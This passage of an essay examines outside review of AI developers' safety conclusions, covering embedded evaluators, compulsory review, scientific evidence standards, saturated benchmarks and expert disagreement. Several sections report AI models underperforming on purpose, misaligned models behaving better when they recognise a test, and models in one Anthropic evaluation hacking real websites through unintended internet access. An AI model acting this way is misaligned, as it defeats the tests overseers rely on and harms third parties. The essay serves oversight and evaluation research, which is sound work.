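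The small number of evaluators is another limit. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Banks get whole teams that follow procedures established over decades, and six people with an employee's access also have as much to read as an employee. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

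### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
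- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

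Transluce's reviewers will have much less access than an employee, as *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and equipment. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will be able to see what the reviewers could not examine.

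Apollo's agreement does not let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which makes it harder for someone with bad news to reach them quietly. Von Arx also complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

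Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Agreeing the scope with the developer also brings back part of the problem with seeking review only when the developer has doubts. A company that helps choose the questions will tend to choose those it already worries about, so every review may miss a mistake it has never suspected.

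### Proposals to make review compulsory

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give reviewers time they lack at the current pace of releases.

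David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The worry is reasonable, because a fixed cost that Anthropic would hardly notice could bankrupt a start-up. A law that applied only to the largest developers would mostly avoid this. Soder and Oueslati even expect compulsory review to help small developers by creating a larger and cheaper market for expertise that those developers cannot afford to employ in-house.

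Anthropic had been circulating a more cautious bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

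The court requirement matters most here because a reviewer will often conclude that a developer has not shown its model to be safe, which falls far short of proving that catastrophe is imminent. Under the draft, the government apparently could not stop a release on that finding alone. Without licensing, it would also be easier for a developer to shop around for a lenient evaluator. Soder and Oueslati propose that the EU's AI Office accredit and oversee evaluators. Common Dreams goes further and calls for public licensing of the models themselves, arguing that nobody can pay compensation after an existential catastrophe.

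### Reviewing a random share

Even with a good law, there may not be enough experts to examine every conclusion in depth. Random sampling would make better use of those available. Whenever a developer considered a safety question clear, it would record its conclusion and reasons in a register, and an outside body would pick some entries at random for full review. In the security audits Krell has seen, by contrast, two auditors report on the areas they had time to reach and know nothing about the rest.

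Suppose the register has 200 "clear" conclusions, ten of which are wrong, and reviewers examine a random 20. Their sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones. If reviewers recognise only half the errors they come across, their chance of finding one falls to about 40%. Finding no errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if 26 of the 200 conclusions were wrong, a sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20. Several years of samples would give a much better idea of how far to trust the developer's "clear" conclusions.

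Sampling is a poor defence against a single catastrophic mistake, because reviewing one conclusion in ten misses any particular error at least nine times in ten. Outsiders should therefore review every conclusion about pandemics or loss of control, and sampling is better suited to the many conclusions where a mistake would do limited harm. The register also has to include the assumptions behind each conclusion. Nobody at Anthropic would have listed "the classifiers are running on the contractor platforms" as a safety finding, yet the company's February risk rating depended on it.

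Sampling also addresses the worry that staff will grow careless if they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. Engineers can rely on outsiders to check their work when every conclusion is reviewed, but not when outsiders examine one in ten and nobody knows which until the developer has committed itself. Staff also have more to lose from a mistake if each error that reviewers find leads to a larger sample the following year.

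## How scientists decide that a question is settled

Reviewers who select a developer's conclusion from a register need a standard for judging whether the evidence is strong enough. Scientists also need one to decide when to stop testing a claim and start relying on it. No higher authority can decide for them, so each field has developed its own rules, which sometimes fail.

### Five sigma

Particle physicists often look for a new particle by counting the products of collisions. Known processes (the "background") yield a predictable number of events at each energy, and a new particle would add more, which appear as a bump on a graph. Chance can also produce a bump, so physicists calculate the probability that the background alone would produce an excess at least as large as the one they saw. By convention, they claim a discovery only if this probability, the p-value, is no more than about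 1 in 3.5 million. They call this standard five sigma because a quantity that follows a bell curve has that chance of landing more than five standard deviations above its average.

The calculation assumes that there is no particle, so its result is not the probability that the particle doesn't exist, as *Higgs in a box* (2022) explains. *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma* (Lyons, 2013) gives an example of how misleading the figure can be. Suppose the background should produce 1 event, a proposed particle would raise the total to 10, and physicists count 10. The result passes five sigma and fits the particle perfectly. They then collect ten times as much data, so they expect 10 events without the particle and 100 with it, and they count 31. This also passes five sigma, because the background would almost never produce 31 events. But the particle would be even less likely to produce so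 few, and the data favour "no particle" over "this particle" by about 100 million to one, though a sensible physicist would suspect that both hypotheses are wrong.

The five-sigma threshold comes from experience rather than theory. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces it to the 1960s, when physicists were searching large numbers of graphs for new particles. According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), chance produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists who look at enough graphs should expect several every year. The advice in the 1960s was that a bump below about five sigma "calls only for a repeat of the experiment".

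Five sigma is much weaker protection against other kinds of mistake. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) points out that the threshold is not meant to compensate for errors in the background model, the implausibility of a claim, or the consequences of announcing a false discovery. Lyons calculates that if uncertainty about the equipment and assumptions dominates a five-sigma result, and physicists have underestimated that uncertainty by a factor of two, the true figure is 2.5 sigma, which chance alone would produce about once in 160 tries.

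Lyons would rather match the threshold to the claim. He suggests three sigma for a process that accepted theory already predicts, seven for a whole new family of particles, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. For results that depend heavily on assumptions, he passes on a proposal from his colleague Bob Cousins that physicists work out how large a hidden error would have to be to overturn the result, and then ask whether an error of that size is plausible.

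### Repeating the work

Physicists also want a separate group to get the same result. Two collaborations, CDF and D0, looked for the top quark with different detectors at the same American accelerator. *Signal Significance in Particle Physics* reports that both considered p-values of about 1 in 1,000 too weak to claim a discovery. With roughly twice as much data, CDF's p-value fell to 1 in a million and D0's to 2 in a million, and both groups claimed to have observed the particle. Neither p-value quite meets the five-sigma threshold, but a fault in one detector could not explain the other's result.

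Medical researchers repeat trials too, and they have to know when to stop, because an unnecessary trial gives some patients a worse treatment. They often pool the results and ask whether another trial could change the answer. GRADE, a system that many medical guideline writers use, has described evidence as high quality when further research is very unlikely to change confidence in the estimated effect.

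Suppose trials with 30,000 patients show that a drug prevents 20% of deaths. If a new trial with 500 patients found no benefit, and each trial counted in proportion to its size, the pooled estimate would fall only to 19.7%. Researchers also have to judge whether the trials were well designed, whether their results agree, and whether the patients resemble the people doctors will treat. Miller notes in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that researchers who rank medical evidence differently can draw different conclusions from the same studies.

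Pooling trials reduces the error from having too few patients, but it can't correct a flaw that all the trials share. If every trial excluded people over 80, a hundred more trials with the same exclusion would not show whether the drug is safe for an 85-year-old.

### The BICEP2 announcement

In March 2014, a team of astronomers announced that BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, had found traces of gravitational waves from the birth of the universe. According to the theory of inflation, the universe expanded enormously in its first tiny fraction of a second. This expansion would have produced gravitational waves, which would have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarisation of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Finding the pattern would have been strong evidence for inflation.

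*Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2* (Ade, Aikin and colleagues, 2014) reports three seasons of observations of about 1% of the sky. The swirling pattern in the polarization was more than five sigma stronger than expected without gravitational waves. Fitting a model that included the waves ruled out a wave strength of zero at seven sigma, or odds of about 1 in 300 billion.

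The team worked hard to rule out a fault in the telescope, and the signal did come from the sky. They split the data in various ways and subtracted one part from the other, which cancels a real signal from the sky but leaves many instrumental errors behind. They also compared their maps with those of BICEP1, an earlier telescope with a different kind of detector, and found the excess again at about three sigma.

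The polarised light that BICEP2 detected could have come from dust in our own galaxy rather than from the early universe. Measurements at several frequencies can tell the two apart, because dust shines more strongly at higher ones. BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, 150 gigahertz, so the team estimated the dust from five models, which predicted a signal five to ten times too weak to explain what they saw.

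In all the models, about 5 or 6% of the dust's light in that patch was polarised, and no public data were good enough to check this. Ade and colleagues calculated that in one model a share of about 13% would account for the whole signal. (The signal's strength depends on the square of the share, so 2.6 times the polarisation gives almost seven times the signal.) They judged that 13% was well above the values astronomers usually assume. Their calculation is close to the exercise that Cousins recommends.

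They could also make a rough comparison with BICEP1's maps at 100 gigahertz, but this disfavored dust at only 1.7 sigma. Of 500 simulations in which the signal was dust, 45 looked even less like dust than the real data did, so dust would produce a result like this about one time in 11. The odds against a chance fluctuation were 300 billion to one, but the claim about the early universe required ruling out both chance and dust, so it could be no stronger than the evidence against dust. When they published the paper in June, they acknowledged that the models could not rule out enough dust to explain the entire signal.

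Other data settled the matter. The Planck satellite had mapped the polarisation of the whole sky at seven frequencies, up to 353 gigahertz, where dust is bright. By May, *A joint analysis of Planck and BICEP2 B modes* (2014) had combined the two experiments' results, allowing for uncertainty about dust. The BICEP2 and Planck teams then pooled their data. In February 2015, *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015) reported strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves.

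Planck was much less sensitive than BICEP2 in any one patch of sky, but it could correct BICEP2's result because it measured dust at frequencies BICEP2 did not observe. Replication with a similar instrument had not revealed the error. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (Ade, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) again reported an excess above five sigma, using five receivers much like BICEP2's, but they had observed the same patch of sky at the same frequency, so the same dust was in their data.

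Statistical significance accounts only for errors that vary from one measurement to the next. If an error affects every measurement in the same way, more data make the wrong answer look more certain. An AI developer that tests a model a thousand times with the same inadequate prompts has the same problem as an astronomer who observes at only one frequency, because repeating the measurement can't reveal the error.

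The BICEP2 team released its measurements so that others could do fuller studies, which made the mistake easier to correct. The correction took 11 months, and the error did little harm beyond embarrassment. Few people would want to wait that long to find out whether a model already on sale can help someone make a weapon.

### When experts agree

People who cannot assess the evidence themselves usually rely on what experts agree on. Miller argues that agreement is good evidence only when knowledge is the best explanation for it. Experts can also agree by luck, because they share a bias, or because they find it useful to present a united front. In 1956, leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

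Miller sets three conditions for ruling out such explanations:

- The experts share basic standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their main terms, so that the agreement is more than verbal.
- Different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- The experts are socially diverse, which includes having different sources of money.

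Miller defends the last condition with an imaginary case. Suppose population studies and chemical studies all indicate that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and you learn that tobacco companies paid for them all. The evidence is as varied as before, but the funding now explains the agreement at least as well as the conclusion being true does. By this standard, agreement among a developer's own staff is weak evidence that a model is safe, however many of them agree.

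Diversity isn't enough by itself, because different biases can lead to the same wrong conclusion. For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, scientists agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist's paper had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria were to blame, and physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to object, since they could sell a patient antacids for years but a course of antibiotics only once. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to show that the consensus was wrong. He and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

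In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, the philosopher Peter Vickers proposes a stricter test for "future-proof" science, meaning claims that no later discovery will overturn. At least 95% of the relevant scientists must be willing to state the claim without hedging and call it an established fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse in its perspectives. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he advises people to examine only the community, not the underlying evidence. He says no claim that met these criteria has ever been overturned. One of his examples is continental drift, which scientists accepted before they had instruments that could measure the continents moving. The instruments later confirmed it.

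Mößner (2023) reviewed Vickers's book in *Science evaluation and future‑proof science* and asked when exactly a community is diverse enough. Vickers replies in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* that his criteria are sufficient but not necessary, so he can make them strict and leave doubtful cases out. He says 19th-century physics, whose confident consensus collapsed when relativity and quantum mechanics arrived, fails these strict criteria because the physicists were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries.

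That reply makes the perfect record less impressive, because a critic can find some lack of diversity in almost any consensus that later failed. It is also hard to know whether ulcer specialists in 1970 would have passed the test. The test works best for narrow claims that thousands of people have studied for decades, such as "smoking causes cancer". It can rarely apply to a weeks-old AI model that almost nobody outside the company has examined.

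### The cost of being wrong

Another of Vickers's critics, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, asks what practical advantage certainty has over being pretty sure. The answer depends on what people will do with the claim. Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Showing that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison should require much better evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

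The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Physicists allow for it by demanding stronger evidence to announce a new particle (five sigma) than to rule out a proposed one (usually 95% confidence). One reason, according to *Bayes and Frequentism* (2013), is that a false discovery is embarrassing and a false exclusion is less dramatic. In AI safety, by contrast, the worse mistake is to rule out a danger that is real. A developer should therefore need much stronger evidence to rule a danger out than to take precautions against it.

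Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) shows that such choices begin long before anyone accepts a hypothesis. Her main example is a 1978 study of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists could not agree on some slides and decided those by majority vote.

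A pathologist who counts every borderline case as harmless makes dioxins look safer and puts the public at risk, while one who counts them all as cancer may impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. The study also had only 50 female rats at each dose, so the researchers could not have detected the effect if the lowest dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. A reader who saw only "no significant effect at this dose" might conclude that the dose was safe.

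In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should not, because they cannot know every use that people will make of a result. Suppose a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate a child. If the scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, the same standard of evidence is applied to both uses, and it will be wrong for one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should instead report a probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide.

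Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and so has still judged the evidence sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses of that kind either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Steele agrees with Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid such judgements in practice. Douglas's example is also a problem for Jeffrey's view, because someone who receives only a final probability cannot see how the pathologists treated the borderline slides.

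Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful. A developer that calls a risk "low" or "acceptable" has mixed its estimate of the danger with its view of how much danger other people should bear. If it instead published a probability and explained the main choices behind it, outsiders could accept the estimate and still object to the release.

### What an outside check is worth

To make the decision, Jeffrey multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a skater thinks the ice has an 80% chance of holding. If staying off is worth 0, skating is worth 1 and falling in is worth −1, the sum for going is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the skater should go. If falling in is worth −10, the sum is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, and the skater should stay off, even though the ice is just as likely to hold.

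The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the value of outside review. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 new models, or 50, are dangerous. The developers' internal assessments clear 20% of the dangerous models, which is 10, and 90% of the 950 safe ones, which is 855. About 1.2% of the 865 cleared models are therefore dangerous.

Suppose outside reviewers examine every cleared model and catch half of the dangerous ones, and each dangerous model would otherwise cause $1 billion of harm. Reviewing 865 models would then prevent $5 billion of harm, so each review is worth up to about $5.8 million. If the internal assessments miss 60% of dangerous models instead, each review is worth up to about $17 million.

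| | Internal assessment misses 20% | Internal assessment misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models cleared | 10 | 30 |
| Safe models cleared | 855 | 855 |
| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | 1.2% | 3.4% |
| Most that a review of each cleared model is worth | $5.8 million | $17 million |

The size of the harm matters as much as the quality of the assessment. If a dangerous model would do $100 billion of damage and internal assessments miss only 1% of dangerous models, outside review is still worth about $29 million per cleared model. An assessment good enough to settle a question about a minor harm may therefore be far from good enough for a catastrophic one.

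The example leaves out false alarms. If reviewers wrongly held up 10% of the safe models they examined, and each delay cost $20 million, each review would be worth about $2 million less. The example also assumes that every dangerous model does the full damage unless reviewers catch it, that catching it prevents all the harm, and that money can measure the loss. The $5.8 million is the value of a review to everyone combined, and a review would be worth less to a developer that would pay for only part of the damage.

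The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers catch half of what the developer missed. If they use the same tests and catch only 5%, a review in the first case is worth less than $600,000. The developer's miss rate is also uncertain. The company cannot calculate it from its records, because they list any dangerous model that its tests missed as safe.

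## How weak measurement and expert disagreement keep AI safety questions open

A developer can work out how a test might miss a danger, even though it cannot count the dangers its tests have missed. It can conclude from a low score on a test of a dangerous ability that the model lacks that ability only if staff drew out the model's best performance, the test still separates dangerous levels of ability from safe ones, and the model did not deliberately underperform. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the model with the tools, computing power and training it had during the test.

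### Failures that come from the test

Whether a test detects an ability can depend on how the test is run. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their picks with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 48% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, no better than chance, and 60% on its highest. A tester who tried only the lowest setting would have reported that Fable 5 had no judgement of this kind. Models' stated preferences also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals was reversed. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, models did 17 points better when that question was hidden.

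Measuring the best a model can do usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some outside evaluators get with a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try out tools on a small practice set and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run each task six times and check whether the model had enough room to reason. The choice of tools does not always matter, though. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR could be understating models' abilities by not testing them with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, but a correction to the post adds that METR had tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 and found no significant difference.

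A model can also fail at a task by chance. If it succeeds 2% of the time, it has about a 67% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a set of 20, but someone who can try 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one success. This matters most when one success is enough to cause harm.

Testers may also misunderstand the conditions of their own test when they interpret its results. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic ran an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

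### Tests that models have outgrown

A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right. Developers can then no longer use it to show that a model is below a dangerous level, because a model whose ability is just beyond what the test can measure scores much the same as one far beyond it.

This problem affects METR's best-known measure. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours.

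An estimate of a model's time horizon is only as reliable as the test tasks near that length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks in its January suite took people eight hours or more, and that METR had measured the human time for only five of those. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was estimated at 16 hours or more, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five tasks in the suite were that long. In May, METR added a warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

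If a model fails all five tasks in a test, the developer still cannot rule out a 45% success rate on such tasks, because a model with that rate would fail all five about one time in 20. If the model failed 100 tasks out of 100, the developer could rule out any rate above about 3%. A shortage of hard tasks also makes the results depend more on analysts' choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the curve fitting that lowered recent models' estimated time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

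METR updated its time horizon measure in November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The longer tasks should keep the measure working for a while, but they are expensive because a person has to complete each one to establish how long it takes, which can mean a month of work.

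Anthropic has the same trouble with its own tests. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that its clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in ability, The Next Web reported. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, observes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with noticeably less conviction. (In February, with most of its autonomy tests already saturated, it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.)

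Two of Anthropic's measures also gave different impressions of how far Model 2, an internal model in the August report, was ahead of Mythos 5. Its lead on the company's general capability index was about 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates with a month of progress. On a test of how well the models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. Applying a threshold such as "twice as fast" or "as good as a scarce expert" requires knowing the size of that difference.

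A high score does not prove that a model is dangerous either. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. METR itself has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. But METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents can now recreate complex programs that would take a person weeks. So when a test saturates, the developer loses its evidence that the model is safe but doesn't gain much evidence that it is dangerous.

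### Models that recognise a test

Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. Longterm Wiki puts this "evaluation awareness" at 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though any such figure depends on how artificial the tests look. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) warns that capable models may also hold back on tests of ability, and METR uses automated monitors to catch this.

In August, Anthropic argued that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests for misalignment. Mowshowitz replied that it undermines them much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. He is right to separate the two cases, because a badly misaligned model has a reason to behave better when it notices a test, while a well-behaved model acts the same either way. Suppose one model in 20 is misaligned and the others always pass. If the test catches 90% of the misaligned models, a pass lowers the risk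 from 5% to about 0.5%. If the misaligned models recognise the test and it catches only 20% of them, a pass lowers the risk only to about 4%.

According to Longterm Wiki, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, identifies an "evaluation gap" as a central finding. This is the gap between models' test results and their behaviour in use, and it can make a model look better or worse than it is. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real applications.

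### Results that expire

A test result describes a model together with its tools and computing budget. In the TASTE study, Fable 5 rose from chance to 60% with more reasoning and no new training. Bengio and colleagues report that the large gains of 2025 came mostly without bigger training runs, while the length of software task that the best systems could complete in half of attempts grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. A developer that retested only after a big training run would have missed much of this improvement.

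Even specialists misjudge how long a result will last. On 14 January 2026, when the best time horizon was about five hours, Cotra guessed that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

A risk report can be out of date on the day it appears. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. It included Model 2, but that model had not been through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

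### How often experts agree

When tests cannot settle a question, developers turn to expert judgement, which the TASTE study shows can be unreliable. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. The study measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

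Before the discussions, preferences matched 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and 59% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident. Afterwards, they matched 49% of the time across all levels of confidence, but 68% of the time when the researcher felt strongly confident. Strong confidence was therefore a much better sign of a match after an argument with a colleague than before one. The samples were small, with 65 comparisons behind the 68%.

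To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would match the chosen answers 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where they could compare researchers directly. The best AI model, Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, give or take about ten points, so a developer short of reviewers could not yet rely on a model for this kind of judgement.

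Even on the cases that looked clearest to one expert, another would have chosen differently about a quarter of the time. This is limited evidence about safety verdicts, because the researchers were judging which research was worth doing, not whether a model was dangerous. They also worked fast. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* calculated that each proposal got about ten minutes, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

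Answers to surveys about AI risk itself vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10% or more. The median was higher, at 10%, when the question covered only disasters caused by people losing control of AI, even though the broader question included those disasters too.

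This spread refutes the claim that experts agree the risk is negligible, but it is weak evidence about any particular model. The survey took place in 2023, before any of the models discussed here existed, and publishing on machine learning does not make someone good at forecasting or at judging biological weapons. The odd effect of the wording also suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

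Experts also disagree on narrower questions, such as how much AI speeds up AI progress. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Part of the difference is that METR had new evidence and Greenblatt was making a forecast. But METR's range alone extends well below and well above a doubling, the level in Anthropic's policy that helps determine whether outside review is mandatory.

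### What disagreement is evidence of

Philosophers have argued since the 2000s about whether disagreement among qualified people who have seen the evidence means that the answer is unclear. They usually discuss "epistemic peers", people who have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it.

David Christensen imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, one getting $43 and the other $45. Both are usually reliable, and neither has any special reason to think the other slipped this time, so each should treat the two answers as about equally likely. Adam Elga defends a general rule, the equal-weight view. When you and a friend disagree, you should be as confident in your answer as you would have been, before knowing what your friend thinks, that you would be right if the two of you disagreed. Otherwise, Elga argues, you could favour your own answer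 in every dispute and eventually conclude that you were the better judge, without ever checking who had been right.

The rule also works when one person is more accurate than the other. Suppose a developer's specialist answers yes-or-no questions about dangerous abilities correctly 95% of the time, an outsider does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the specialist will be right in 19% of cases (0.95 × 0.2), and only the outsider in 4% (0.05 × 0.8). When they disagree, the specialist is right 19 times out of 23, or 83% of the time. Disagreement from the less accurate outsider more than triples the specialist's chance of being wrong, from 5% to 17%.

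Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view discards the original evidence. Suppose the test results support a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. One expert reads them correctly and says 20%, while another misreads a graph and says 80%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%, even though the results support 20%. Kelly thinks other people's opinions are evidence to be weighed alongside the original evidence, so the expert who read the graph correctly may move less. Christensen replies that this expert can only tell who misread the graph by relying on the disputed reading.

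Kelly may be right about what the first expert should believe. But a rule about outside review also has to work for mistaken developers, who likewise think they have read the graph correctly. Equal weight is therefore the better guide for deciding whether to ask for a review, while Kelly's view is better for the reviewers, because they can look at the graph instead of averaging two opinions.

Real experts are rarely peers, since a developer's staff have seen far more of the evidence than their critics. Elga also allows people to discount those they think are wrong about many related questions. A company could use this to dismiss everyone who worries about AI. Christensen answers that a reason for discounting someone must be independent of the dispute, such as a poor record on similar questions. A critic's lack of data could be such a reason, but a company that refused to share the data could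 not respectably use it.

### Which dissent should count

One objection to the clear-enough standard is that if a single stubborn dissenter could make any safety conclusion unclear, a developer could never decide anything alone. For example, in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people. Mother Jones reports that even most people in the AI safety community think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

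A developer can take dissent seriously without giving every dissenter a veto, but before outvoting a dissenter, it should find out how many separate lines of evidence the majority has. Suppose ten experts, each right 80% of the time, consider a question that starts out at even odds. Nine say a model is safe and one says it is dangerous. Each opinion shifts the odds by a factor of four toward the answer it supports, so if the experts' mistakes are unrelated, the odds that the model is safe are 4⁸ to one, or about 65,000 to one. If the nine all relied on the same benchmark and would all be wrong together, they count as a single opinion, which the dissenter's opinion cancels, leaving the odds even.

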